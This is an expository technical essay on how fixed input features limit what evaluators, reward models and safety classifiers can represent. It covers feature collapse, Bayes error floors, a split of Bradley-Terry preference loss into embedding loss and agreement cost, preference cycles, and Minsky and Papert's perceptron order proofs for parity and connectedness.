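# What Fixed Input Features Prevent Evaluators and Reward Models from Representing

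## Evaluators, features and what it means to fix them

An evaluator is a function, learned from data, that gives an input a score or a label. A chess program, for example, searches some moves ahead and uses an evaluator to score each position it reaches, often in units of a pawn. An evaluator becomes a reward model when developers train or select another system to score highly on it. Chatbot developers use a reward model to score a language model's answers, then train the language model further to produce answers that score highly. A safety classifier is an evaluator that labels text, images or a model's internal activity as acceptable or harmful.

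In many evaluators, one step converts the input into a list of numbers, and a later step computes the score from those numbers alone. If the designers fix the first step before training, it limits what the evaluator can represent, and more training can't remove that limit.

### The score as two steps

Write x for the input. A feature map, written φ, turns x into a list of numbers φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φₖ(x)), and each number in the list is a feature. A scoring head, written g, turns the list into a score:

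score(x) = g(φ(x))

In a traditional chess program, φ might list material, mobility, king safety and pawn structure, each as White's value minus Black's. The head is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so g(φ(x)) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x). Programmers tune the weights on large collections of games. The head can also be a neural network, a layered function with many adjustable weights, which can combine features in far more complicated ways than adding them.

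Features are fixed when φ is set before the head is trained and does not change during that training. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a paper on robots that learn what people want from them, describes a finite feature list as a truncation of the full space of reward functions, whether the head is a weighted sum or a neural network. In the formula, the head receives only φ(x), so the most a more expressive head can do is make better use of the same list.

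### What the head learns from

One common training signal is the labelled score. People rate inputs, and training adjusts the head to reduce the average squared difference between its output and their ratings. If the labels are yes or no, as they usually are for a safety classifier, the head outputs a probability instead. Robot learning also uses this method. Liu's course notes, *Reward Learning*, describe training a classifier to tell successful states from unsuccessful ones and then using its output as a reward.

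The other common signal is the pairwise preference. A person sees two answers to the same question, y and y′, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to scores. Writing r for the reward model's score, it sets

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a three-point lead gives about 0.95. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, notes that this loss is about 0.693 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the preferred answer's lead grows. According to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the loss has become the default objective for reward models that learn from pairs.

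The model relies on strong assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number for each option determines them, only the difference between two options' numbers matters, and comparisons are independent of one another and unaffected by who makes them. It acknowledges that real preferences often violate these assumptions.

Ratings and pairwise preferences gave similar results when Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same prompts and answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, their best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, their best model trained only on pairs scored 92.7, and a combination of both signals reached 94.1. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering the squared error on individual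 scores also lowers an upper bound on the error in pairwise predictions. When the features are fixed, training on either signal adjusts g and leaves φ unchanged.

### Three ways of fixing features, and the alternative

The oldest way to get features is to write them by hand. A programmer decides that material matters in chess, or that a robot should track the distance between a cup and a laptop, and writes code to compute that quantity. The designer knows what every feature means, and a good list lets the head learn from few examples. But Bobu and colleagues consider it impossible, for most real tasks, to name every relevant feature in advance.

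A designer can instead write a list of criteria and have people, or another model, judge each one. The features are then verdicts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this design to train language models on medical and scientific questions. In one version a language model checks each criterion separately and returns cⱼ = 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

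reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here, hand-set weights replace a trained head. The criteria can be a generic list used for every prompt, with entries such as "response is concise", or a separate list of 7 to 20 items for each prompt. A judge who reads the whole answer can use anything in it to assess a criterion, so these features are much richer than a word count. But a quality that no criterion covers can affect the total only by influencing the verdict on another criterion.

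The remaining way is to take the features from an existing network. An encoder is a neural network that turns text or images into a vector, called an embedding. The encoder is frozen if its weights stay unchanged while the head is trained. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) feeds an image, a prompt and a response into a frozen vision-language model, averages the model's internal state over the response, and scores the result with one weighted sum. In the smallest version, training adjusts 2,048 weights and leaves the encoder's roughly two billion unchanged. *OR Else* puts a larger head, a small neural network with about a million weights, on a frozen language model.

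The main reason to fix the features is to save computation. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) computed the embeddings of its training answers once and trained heads on the stored vectors. Training and evaluating a small network this way took 28 seconds on a CPU, compared with 4,755 seconds on a GPU for a reward model that adapted a two-billion-parameter language model.

A frozen encoder's features are fixed, but they were learned in earlier training on large amounts of data rather than chosen by hand. A proof that assumes only that φ stays the same while the head trains therefore covers frozen encoders as fully as it covers piece counts in chess. The result may not carry over if the proof assumes a short list of features, or features picked without any knowledge of the kind of task to come. Two answers with the same word count are also easy to find, but whether two different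 texts ever get the same embedding has to be measured.

Even here, the features depend partly on human choice. Li and colleagues trained none of the encoder's weights, but they used a labelled benchmark to choose which of its internal layers to read. The layer they chose gave accuracy 5.8 points higher than the last layer.

The alternative to fixed features is end-to-end training, in which every weight between the raw input and the score can change. *CRISP* (2026), a project on judging what is culturally appropriate, adds a weighted sum on top of a language model's final internal vector and trains the whole model. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes this combination of a language model and a linear layer as widely used. A linear head on a frozen encoder has the same formula, a weighted sum of a computed vector, so the formula alone doesn't show whether the features are fixed.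 That depends on which weights the training changes. When φ is trainable, training can use errors on the training examples to change the features so that they carry a property they previously left out.

Even end-to-end training cannot recover information that the raw input lacks. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models judge scientific answers with citations. The people could open the cited sources, but the models saw only the answers, so retraining them on the same inputs could not have taught them what the sources contained.

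### A grader that sees length and citations

One small example can carry most of the argument. Suppose a grader scores written answers to factual questions. The full input x holds the question, the answer and the pages the answer cites. The grader, however, sees two features:

φ(x) = (number of words, number of citations)

Whether the cited pages support the claims attached to them is a missing property, meaning that the correct score depends partly on it but the features do not determine it. Suppose also that the raters who supply the training labels are careful, open every cited page and mark accordingly.

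Suppose two answers to the same question each have 300 words and six citations. All six pages that answer A cites support its claims, but the pages that answer B cites are about other things. Raters prefer A. The grader's input is (300, 6) for both answers, so it must give them the same score. Under Bradley-Terry, equal scores give a predicted probability of exactly one half that a rater prefers A.

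*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model close to this toy example. Its platform showed users two answers from chatbots with web search and collected about 12,000 votes. Adding answer features to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes gave a coefficient of 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. An answer one unit longer, on the normalised scale of the fit, would therefore win about 58% of otherwise even contests. The paper also used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in a sample of about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. These are correlations, as the paper stresses, but they suggest that voters liked citations with little regard for whether the cited pages supported the claims.

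Other raters weigh citations differently. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers and found that a lead of one standard deviation in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, after accounting for length, content and the variety of sources. So the weight on citations in a grader like this one could well be positive or negative depending on whose judgments it was trained on, and either way the grader would not measure whether the citations were any good.

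### Limits of representation, and faults that resemble them

Fixed features can restrict an evaluator in three ways:

- Collapse: two inputs that deserve different scores have the same features, so no scoring head can tell them apart.
- Too simple a scoring rule: the features do determine the correct score, but the head belongs to a family of functions, such as weighted sums, that cannot compute it from them.
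- Too few features: a task may call for any of a large family of scoring functions, and a fixed list of that length is too short for weighted sums to express them all.

Each is a case of misspecification, meaning that the correct scoring function is not one the evaluator can express. Answers A and B are an example of collapse. The same grader's rule would be too simple if the correct score depended on citations per hundred words, because its features determine that ratio but no weighted sum of length and count equals it.

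Evaluators also go wrong for reasons unrelated to representation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, separates the questions of which functions a network can represent, whether training finds a good one, and whether that function holds up on new data. To apply this distinction, one can imagine having unlimited correct labels on an arbitrarily fine scale and a training procedure that always finds the best available head. Any remaining error comes from the features or the form of the head.

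A shortage of data fails this test. A grader trained on ten ratings may badly misjudge how much length matters. Ten thousand ratings would correct that error, but the grader would still give A and B the same score.

Wrong labels are easier to confuse with a missing property, because both can produce the same scores. Suppose someone replaced the two-feature grader with a network that read every answer and every cited page, and trained it on votes like those in *Search Arena*. The network could represent the difference between a supporting and an irrelevant citation, but it would learn from the votes that the difference hardly counts. Fixing this would take better raters rather than better features, which is why the example assumes raters who check the pages. Even conscientious raters disagree, though. In the data of Wang and colleagues, raw agreement on which answer was better, and by how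 much, was 0.489 on a measure where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 only after they discarded outlying judgments and pairs with no clear winner.

A badly chosen output scale is a milder fault. Because Bradley-Terry uses only the differences between scores, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Someone who reads zero as "acceptable" has misread the scale, but the ranking may be fine. A scale can also be too coarse. Wang and colleagues found that in 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating on a five-point scale, annotators who compared them directly still consistently preferred one. Finer ratings or direct comparisons can separate such answers if their features differ, but A and B have the same features, so they tie on any scale.

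## Inputs with identical features must receive identical scores

Answers A and B tie for a reason that has nothing to do with graders in particular. If two inputs x and x′ have the same features, then φ(x) = φ(x′), and applying the head to both sides gives

g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′))

This proof holds for any g, however it was trained, so neither more data nor a larger head can separate A from B.

All inputs with identical features form a cell, and an evaluator can give only one score per cell. If answers have 1 to 1,000 words and 0 to 20 citations, the grader has 21,000 cells. It can therefore give at most 21,000 different scores, although the number of possible answers is far larger.

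Merging inputs often does no harm. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) uses the example f(x) = |x|, which gives every number the same feature value as its negative. This discards necessary information if the correct class depends on the sign, but does no harm if the class depends only on the absolute value. For a yes-or-no question, a single feature with two values would be enough if it always matched the correct answer.

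### The lowest error a head can reach

Collapse costs something when inputs in the same cell deserve different scores. Let Y be the correct label, with Y = 1 for a sound answer and Y = 0 for an unsound one, and let η = P(Y = 1 | φ) be the share of sound answers in a cell. A classifier has to give the whole cell one label. Calling the cell sound is wrong for a share 1 − η of its answers, and calling it unsound is wrong for a share η. The best it can do is to choose the more common label in each cell, so its lowest possible error rate is

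E[min(η, 1 − η)]

where E averages over cells in proportion to how often inputs fall into them. *Leveraging Superfluous Information in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) uses the version for more than two classes, which is one minus the average probability of the most common class. The usual name for this floor is the Bayes error. A model that has reached it has no room left to improve, as *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) points out.

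For squared error, suppose the head gives a cell the score s. Its average squared error there is the variance of Y within the cell plus the squared distance between s and the cell's mean. Setting s to the mean removes the distance but leaves the variance, so the floor is

E[Var(Y | φ)]

Suppose the grader receives 100 answers, all with 300 words and six citations, of which 70 are sound. The best classifier accepts all 100 and makes 30 errors. Accepting 70 at random would produce 42 errors on average. The best numerical score is 0.7 for every answer, which gives a squared error of 0.09 on each sound answer and 0.49 on each unsound one, for an average of 0.21.

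More labels bring the head's expected error closer to this floor but not below it. If the head scores the cell by the average of n randomly chosen labels, its expected squared error on a new answer is 0.21 × (1 + 1/n), which is 0.231 with ten labels and 0.2121 with a hundred. Weighting the two kinds of mistake differently doesn't help much either. If accepting an unsound answer is weighted more than 7/3 as heavily as rejecting a sound one, the best policy is to reject the whole cell, including its 70 sound answers.

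Part of a floor may come from the labels rather than the features. The law of total variance separates the two:

E[Var(Y | φ)] = E[Var(Y | x)] + E[Var(E[Y | x] | φ)]

The expression E[Var(Y | x)] is the noise that would remain even if the evaluator saw the full input, and the rest of the floor is error caused by collapse. In the example the raters are careful, so collapse accounts for all of the 0.21. If they instead mislabelled 5% of answers at random, the floor would rise to about 0.218. About 0.048 of that would be label noise, and the other 0.170 would come from collapse, which is the only part that better features could remove.

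Fixed features can raise the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve, or leave it unchanged, but they can't lower it. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), which studies how well an eavesdropper can guess which website someone is visiting from encrypted traffic, states this as a general result for any transformation of the original data. It also explains why people use features anyway. Estimates of the error from raw packet sequences converged too slowly to be useful, and researchers had generally built their attacks on features instead.

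### A collapse in the features of molecules

In chemistry, many programs that predict a molecule's energy use features chosen by experts. They describe each atom by the distances to its neighbours and the angles between pairs of neighbours. This description correctly ignores the molecule's orientation and the numbering of its atoms, and many researchers thought that it otherwise uniquely identified the arrangement around an atom.

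*On the Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations* (Pozdnyakov, Willatt and colleagues, 2020) showed that different arrangements of neighbours around an atom can have the same distances and angles. Its simplest example has four identical neighbours on a circle around a central atom. If the neighbours are at 0°, 45°, 135° and 180°, the six angles between pairs are 45°, 45°, 90°, 135°, 135° and 180°. Neighbours at 0°, 45°, 90° and 225° give the same angles. No rotation or reflection turns one arrangement into the other, yet any model that uses only these distances and angles must predict the same value for both central atoms.

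The paper then reports energy predictions for a family of methane arrangements built to have the same defect. A model that used distances and angles around the carbon atom had a typical error of 12 kcal/mol. Adding features that described groups of three neighbours at a time reduced the error to 0.011. When the model instead used the original kind of feature around the hydrogen atoms as well as the carbon, the error fell to 0.027, because the hydrogens' features differed between arrangements that had identical carbon features.

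When the features omit a property that affects the correct value, the head is trained on identical features with different correct values, which has an effect like noise. *Complete and Efficient Covariants for 3D Point Configurations* (2024) likens the effect of such ambiguities in molecules to adding a high level of noise to the training data. Unlike ordinary noise, this ambiguity can be removed by switching to features that include the property.

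Extending the list of features to cover larger groups of neighbours doesn't guarantee that every collapse disappears. Domina and Ceriotti (2026), in *Using large language models to probe the limits of atom-centered structural descriptors*, report pairs of different arrangements whose features still match when they describe every group of up to seven neighbours. The most extreme pair places 9,912 atoms on a ring with 20,790 sites, so it won't occur in a real molecule. They say the practical effect of such collapses is not conclusively established, partly because it is hard to tell in complicated cases whether a collapse is why a model performs badly.

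### Two sources of loss in preference learning

Reward models usually learn from pairwise preferences, and here collapse is only one of two things that can keep the loss up. Take a fixed question. Let p(y, y′) be the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer y′, and let m(y, y′) be the share that the reward model predicts under Bradley-Terry, which depends only on the difference r(y) − r(y′). The lowest loss any predictor could reach comes from predicting p itself. Excess loss is the amount by which the reward model exceeds that minimum, and it equals the average of D(p ‖ m), where

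D(p ‖ m) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

This excess loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from the true one. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If 90% of raters prefer A to B but the two have identical features, the grader must predict 50%, and its excess loss on that pair is about 0.37 nats.

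Now let q(y, y′) be the average of p over all pairs of answers that have the same features as y and y′. This is the best prediction that anything working from the features could make. Excess loss then splits exactly:

excess loss = E[D(p ‖ q)] + E[D(q ‖ m)]

The embedding loss, E[D(p ‖ q)], measures how much the raters' preferences vary among pairs that the features do not distinguish. It depends only on φ, so changing the head does not affect it. The agreement cost, E[D(q ‖ m)], measures how far the reward model's predictions are from q. It can stay above zero even with the best possible head, because q may not fit any assignment of one number to each answer.

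To prove this, we write ln(p/m) as ln(p/q) + ln(q/m) and do the same for the other outcome. Since q and m are constant across pairs with the same features, averaging over those pairs replaces p with q wherever p multiplies ln(q/m).

The split assumes that both answers in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the same answer can be drawn twice. It also assumes that the reward depends on an answer only through its features, and that the averages are over the whole population, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. Finally, p pools the raters, so a reward model given the rater's identity could do better than p allows.

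### Three answers that no score can rank

The loss of agreement also often comes from pooling raters. Suppose three raters rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The pooled preferences therefore form a cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability 2/3.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a cycle in which A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 1/3. Under Bradley-Terry, any two of these probabilities determine the third, and *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives the formula. The first two probabilities here require A to beat C with probability 0.8.

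Suppose first that the evaluator has a single yes-or-no feature, which separates C from A and B but gives A and B the same value. Raters prefer A to C one time in three and B to C two times in three, so the average is 1/2. A and B also tie because their features are equal. Every q is therefore 1/2, so equal scores fit perfectly and the agreement cost is zero. But p is 2/3 or 1/3 for every pair of different answers, and D(2/3 ‖ 1/2) is about 0.057 nats. Two answers drawn with replacement differ six times in nine, so the embedding loss is 6/9 × 0.057, or about 0.038 nats.

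With two yes-or-no features, each of the three answers can have a different combination of values. Now q equals p, and the embedding loss is zero. The head can score each answer differently, but it does best by giving all three the same score. Raising A's score a little improves the prediction against B and worsens the prediction against C by the same amount, and any larger change makes the predictions worse overall. Every prediction is again 1/2, and the agreement cost is about 0.038 nats.

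| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no feature | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Two yes-or-no features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The extra feature removed the collapse but did not change the predictions. Someone who looked only at the loss could not tell which problem the evaluator had, although the remedies differ. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trains a model that scores each ordered pair of answers directly, rather than taking the difference between two separate scores. Given both features, such a model could predict all three probabilities of 2/3 and bring the excess loss to zero. Given only one feature, its excess loss would stay at 0.038, because it would still compute each pair's score from features that are the same for A and B.

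Cycles are not inevitable. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that the corresponding gap is zero for the logistic loss if the raters' preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the true reward is among the functions the model can express. The size of the reduction in agreement in practice therefore depends on how the raters disagree with each other.

### What adding features can and cannot do

Suppose a designer lengthens the feature list step by step and never drops anything, so that each longer list determines the shorter ones. Such lists are nested. Each cell of the short list is then a union of cells of the long list, and

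E[D(p ‖ q_short)] = E[D(p ‖ q_long)] + E[D(q_long ‖ q_short)]

Refining nested features cannot increase embedding loss, because a divergence is never negative. The loss stays the same if the new feature is unrelated to preferences within the old cells.

Agreement cost behaves differently. Go round three answers and add up the differences in their scores:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

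The score differences around any loop sum to zero, whatever the scores are. Under Bradley-Terry, each difference is a predicted log-odds, ln(m/(1 − m)), so the predicted log-odds must also sum to zero. The log-odds of q don't have to. In the cycle above, with both features, each one is ln 2, and they sum to about 2.08. The model's log-odds errors around the loop must therefore total at least that much, which gives a lower bound on the agreement cost. If the predictions stay between t and 1 − t, the agreement cost is at least t(1 − t)/18 times the average squared loop sum over random triples of answers. For the cycle, t = 1/3 gives a bound of about 0.012 nats, roughly a third of the true cost.

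Coarse features hide cycles by averaging over them, as the single feature did. A cycle has margin δ if each of its three preferences is at least δ away from 1/2. A cycle with margin 2δ in the raters' preferences p remains a cycle with margin δ in q unless averaging shifts one of the three preferences by more than δ. The amount of cycling with margin δ in q is therefore at least the amount with margin 2δ in p, minus 3e/δ², where e is the mean squared difference between p and q. Refining nested features cannot increase e, so it can raise but not lower this guaranteed amount and the lower bound on agreement cost that follows from it.

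A rising lower bound doesn't mean that the cost itself always rises. Coarse features can create disagreement among preferences that were consistent. Suppose preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and the features merge two equally common answers whose true scores are 4 and −4. Answer D has a true score of 0 and answer E a true score of 2. The merged answers beat D half the time on average, and E beats D 88% of the time. Consistent scores would therefore have E beat the merged answers 88% of the time, but E beats them only 56% of the time. A feature that separated the merged answers would reduce both the embedding loss and the agreement cost to zero.

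With unlimited data and an unrestricted head, adding features never raises the lowest attainable excess loss, because the head can ignore the new features and reproduce what it did before. Any increase in the best head's agreement cost is therefore matched or outweighed by the fall in embedding loss. In a cycle, additional features stop lowering the excess loss.

### Measurements on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

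Researchers have measured both parts of the excess loss on synthetic preferences and on three datasets of human preferences. The synthetic raters belonged to several types, each with its own Bradley-Terry model. Each type's scores combined a shared ranking, a cyclic component that differed between types, and noise, so pooling the types could produce cycles. The features were random binary codes, and the experimenters kept the first d digits of each to get nested feature lists of increasing length.

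The human data came from Jester, in which people rate jokes on a continuous scale; a survey in which people rank types of sushi; and MT-Bench, in which people compare chatbot dialogues. The experimenters converted the Jester ratings into pairwise comparisons and the sushi rankings into the probability that one type beats another. They used two existing sentence encoders to compute the features. They then grouped items with the same features, gave each group a single score, and fitted the scores by gradient descent.

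In all four datasets, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. The example of A, B and C would suggest this pattern, and here it appears in human judgments about things as different as jokes and chatbot dialogues. The pattern was the same when the experimenters repeated the measurement with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model and treats changes in the model's output probabilities as an implied score.

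The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which is harder to interpret. The best attainable total cannot rise when each feature list contains the one before it, so a rise must come from something else, such as a fit that stopped short of the best scores or feature lists that were not truly nested. In the DPO runs, the experimenters kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group, so the scores were not re-optimised for each feature list. The measurements are good evidence that loss moves from collapse to disagreement as features improve, but weaker evidence that a designer should prefer fewer features.

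Training the features together with the head may not solve this problem. In another synthetic experiment, the researchers started with features that were the same for every answer and ran ten rounds, alternately fitting the reward and shifting the mix of answers towards those that scored well. Total excess loss and embedding loss grew over the rounds, while agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of dimensions.

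### Features that are almost identical

The collapse argument's main limitation is that it requires exactly equal features, and two lists of several thousand real numbers are hardly ever exactly equal. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, 2025) prove that a standard text-generating transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, almost surely gives any two different prompts different internal vectors at the last position. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

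The proof assumes smooth components, random starting weights and exact arithmetic, but real computers always round, which can break it. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^32,768 values, while a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows 2^34,000 different texts of 2,000 tokens, so some texts must share a vector even if nobody ever finds a pair. Coarser rounding makes near-matches easy to find. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) measured how often pairs of prompts had almost the same vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. At full precision, such pairs appeared only in the early layers and only under the loosest tolerance. With the model's internal values rounded to 4 bits, near-matches persisted throughout the network and became much more common in its final third.

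Different vectors guarantee that some head can tell two inputs apart, but training may not find it. Trained heads are usually fairly smooth, so a small change in the features produces a small change in the score. Suppose the score can change by at most L for each unit of distance between feature vectors, and two inputs lie a distance d apart while their correct scores differ by Δ. If Ld is smaller than Δ, the average squared error on the two inputs is at least

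((Δ − Ld) / 2)²

With Δ = 1, d = 0.01 and L = 10, the error is at least 0.2025, compared with 0.25 if the two inputs had identical features. A steeper head (larger L) could lower the 0.2025 bound by separating the inputs more, but it would also magnify every irrelevant difference of the same size and typically need more data to get right.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues showed the effect in methane by generating about three million random arrangements of its atoms. No two arrangements had exactly the same features, but some came close. They trained a neural network on distances and angles measured from all the atoms, and its accuracy showed clear signs of levelling off as the training set grew. Adding descriptions of three neighbours at a time cut the error on the full training set by 40%, to about 0.5 kcal/mol. With small training sets, however, the simpler features could do better.

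## Properties that depend on combinations of features

A grader can receive all the information it needs and still score badly because its head only adds features up. Suppose it receives two features of an answer. Let a = 1 if the answer hedges its conclusion and −1 if it states it flatly, and let b = 1 if the evidence on the question is mixed and −1 if it is clear. An answer should hedge exactly when the evidence is mixed, so let the correct score be ab, which is 1 when a and b match and −1 when they don't. The two features determine the correct score, so there is no collapse.

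Suppose the four combinations are equally common and the head computes w₀ + w₁a + w₂b. Then a, b and ab each average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, so the average squared error is

E[(ab − w₀ − w₁a − w₂b)²] = 1 + w₀² + w₁² + w₂²

The best weights are all zero, so the best linear score is 0 for every answer, with an error of 1, and more data won't change that. Adding the feature ab, with a weight of 1, brings the error to 0. This feature contains no new information, since it can be computed from a and b.

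Pairwise preferences run into the same problem. Every linear score r satisfies

r(1, 1) + r(−1, −1) = r(1, −1) + r(−1, 1)

because both sides equal 2w₀. The two good combinations are on the left and the two bad ones on the right, so no linear score ranks both good ones above both bad ones. If raters always prefer the answer that matches the evidence, the Bradley-Terry model does best with equal scores, and its loss stays at 0.693. A classifier that accepts every answer above a threshold can get three of the four combinations right, but never all four.

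Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Matching, which is true when both conditions or neither hold, is its opposite, so a linear head that could compute one could compute the other by reversing its signs.

### Perceptrons and the order of a predicate

The MIT mathematicians Minsky and Papert developed the general theory of such failures. They set out the main results in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) and expanded them into a book, *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied the perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s. In their version, a fixed list of yes-or-no features describes an image of black and white points, and the machine answers yes if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold.

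If a feature could be any function of the image, a weighted sum of features could compute any property, because a designer could make the right answer one of the features. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how many image points each feature could depend on. A predicate is a yes-or-no property of an image. Its order is the smallest k for which it can be computed by comparing a weighted sum of features, each depending on at most k points, with a threshold. The definition allows any number of features and weights of any size, so a predicate of high order cannot be computed this way from features that each depend on only a few points.

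Checking whether two given points are both black has order 1, and so does checking whether at least one is. Exclusive-or has order 2. Some properties that seem to involve the whole image also have low orders. To test whether exactly M points are black, give each point a weight of 2M − 1 and each pair a weight of −2. If m points are black, the sum is

(2M − 1)m − 2 × m(m − 1)/2 = 2Mm − m²

This is M² − (m − M)², so it equals M² only when m = M. Convexity has order at most 3. A figure is not convex if the midpoint between two of its points lies outside it. A separate feature can check each triple of two points and their midpoint, and the machine accepts the figure if no triple fails.

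### Why parity needs a feature that reads every point

Parity extends exclusive-or to n points and is true when the number of black points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that its order is n, so at least one feature must depend on the entire image.

To begin the proof, let xᵢ be 1 if point i is black and 0 if it is white. Any feature that reads at most K points is a weighted sum of products of at most K of these numbers. For example, the exclusive-or of points 1 and 2 is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. So it is enough to consider perceptrons whose features are such products.

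Rearranging the points of an image doesn't change how many are black. If a perceptron computes parity correctly, its sum is therefore on the same side of the threshold for every rearrangement of an image, and so is the average of those sums. Averaging gives all products of the same size the same weight. In an image with m black points, the number of products of size j that equal 1 is

m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1) / j!

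which is a polynomial in m of degree j. The averaged sum, minus the threshold, is therefore a polynomial P(m) of degree at most K.

To compute parity, P must be zero or negative at m = 0, positive at m = 1, zero or negative at m = 2, and so on up to m = n. P therefore switches between positive and non-positive values n times. A polynomial of degree K can do this at most K times, so K must be at least n.

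*A Brief Introduction to Quantum Query Complexity* (2025) uses the same averaging argument to show that a polynomial must have degree n even if it only approximates parity to within a small error.

A perceptron can compute parity if its features can depend on all n points, but it may need many features and very large weights. If every feature is a product of point values, the perceptron needs all 2ⁿ products. If the weighted sum must also be above 2 for odd numbers of black points and below 0 for even numbers, the weight on the product of all n points must exceed 2ⁿ in size. For 20 points, that means about a million products and a weight of more than a million. Minsky and Papert calculated that storing the weights would take about twice as much memory as storing a list of every image with an even number of black points.

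### Connectedness and local features

Many evaluators need to detect whether parts fit together, though few need to compute parity. A figure is connected if its black squares form a single piece. Minsky and Papert proved that connectedness has no bounded order, which means that for any limit on the number of points each feature may read, there is an image size at which the perceptron fails.

Their proof uses a grid of 2m + 1 rows, each with 4m² squares, in which every odd-numbered row is black. The figure is connected exactly when each of the m even-numbered rows has at least one black square. Let xᵢ be the number of black squares in the i-th of these even-numbered rows. Averaging over rearrangements within each row turns an order-K perceptron into a polynomial of degree at most K in x₁, …, xₘ, which must be positive exactly when every xᵢ is. Let xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))², where t runs through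 the integers from 0 to 2m. At each odd t, one even-numbered row has no black squares, and at each even t, they all have some. The polynomial therefore switches between positive and not positive 2m times. Since its degree in t is at most 2K, K must be at least m.

The failure appears in a small case with three even-numbered rows of four squares. One figure has 4, 1 and 1 black squares in those rows, and another has 3, 3 and 0. Only the first is connected. Both have six black squares in those rows, six pairs of black squares in the same row and nine pairs in different rows. If a perceptron of order 2 worked, averaging it over rearrangements would produce another that worked and used only these three counts. But that perceptron would have to give the two figures the same score.

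Minsky and Papert also studied diameter-limited perceptrons. Each feature of such a machine reads a small window of the image, but it can use every point in the window and compute anything from them. Connectedness defeats these machines too, and the proof in *Perceptrons* needs only four figures. Each is a long shape whose left and right ends can take one of two forms, and the ends are too far apart for any window to cover both. Changing the left end alone turns the disconnected figure X₀₀ into the connected figure X₁₀. Changing the right end alone gives X₀₁, which is also connected. Changing both gives X₁₁, which is disconnected. No feature sees both ends, so each change adds the same amount to the sum f whatever is at the other end:

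f(X₁₁) = f(X₁₀) + f(X₀₁) − f(X₀₀)

If f(X₁₀) and f(X₀₁) are above the threshold and f(X₀₀) is below it, f(X₁₁) must also be above it, so the evaluator gets X₁₁ wrong. The same equation ruled out a linear score for hedging. It shows that making each local feature more sophisticated doesn't help if the evaluator only adds the results. For the same reason, a reward model that scored each paragraph of an answer separately and summed the scores couldn't penalise a contradiction between the first paragraph and the last.

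A perceptron may be able to compute a property under one restriction but not the other. The test for exactly one black point has order 2, but no diameter-limited perceptron can perform it on a large image, because the test requires comparing points that are far apart.

### What the theorems do not cover

These theorems apply to a weighted sum with a threshold over fixed features of limited scope, not to networks with intermediate units between the image and the final sum. Minsky and Papert described such a network for parity. For an image of n points, it has n intermediate units, numbered from 0, and unit j outputs 1 if more than j points are black. The final sum adds unit 0, subtracts unit 1, adds unit 2 and so on, so the total is 1 if the number of black points is odd and 0 if it is even. For 20 points this takes 20 intermediate units, compared with about a million products.

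A network can also learn intermediate features during training. Papert's *One AI or Many?* (1988) describes a simulated network that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle, without anyone programming the necessary combination into it. Papert asks why such a simple task took so many repetitions, which is a question about learning rather than about what the network can represent.

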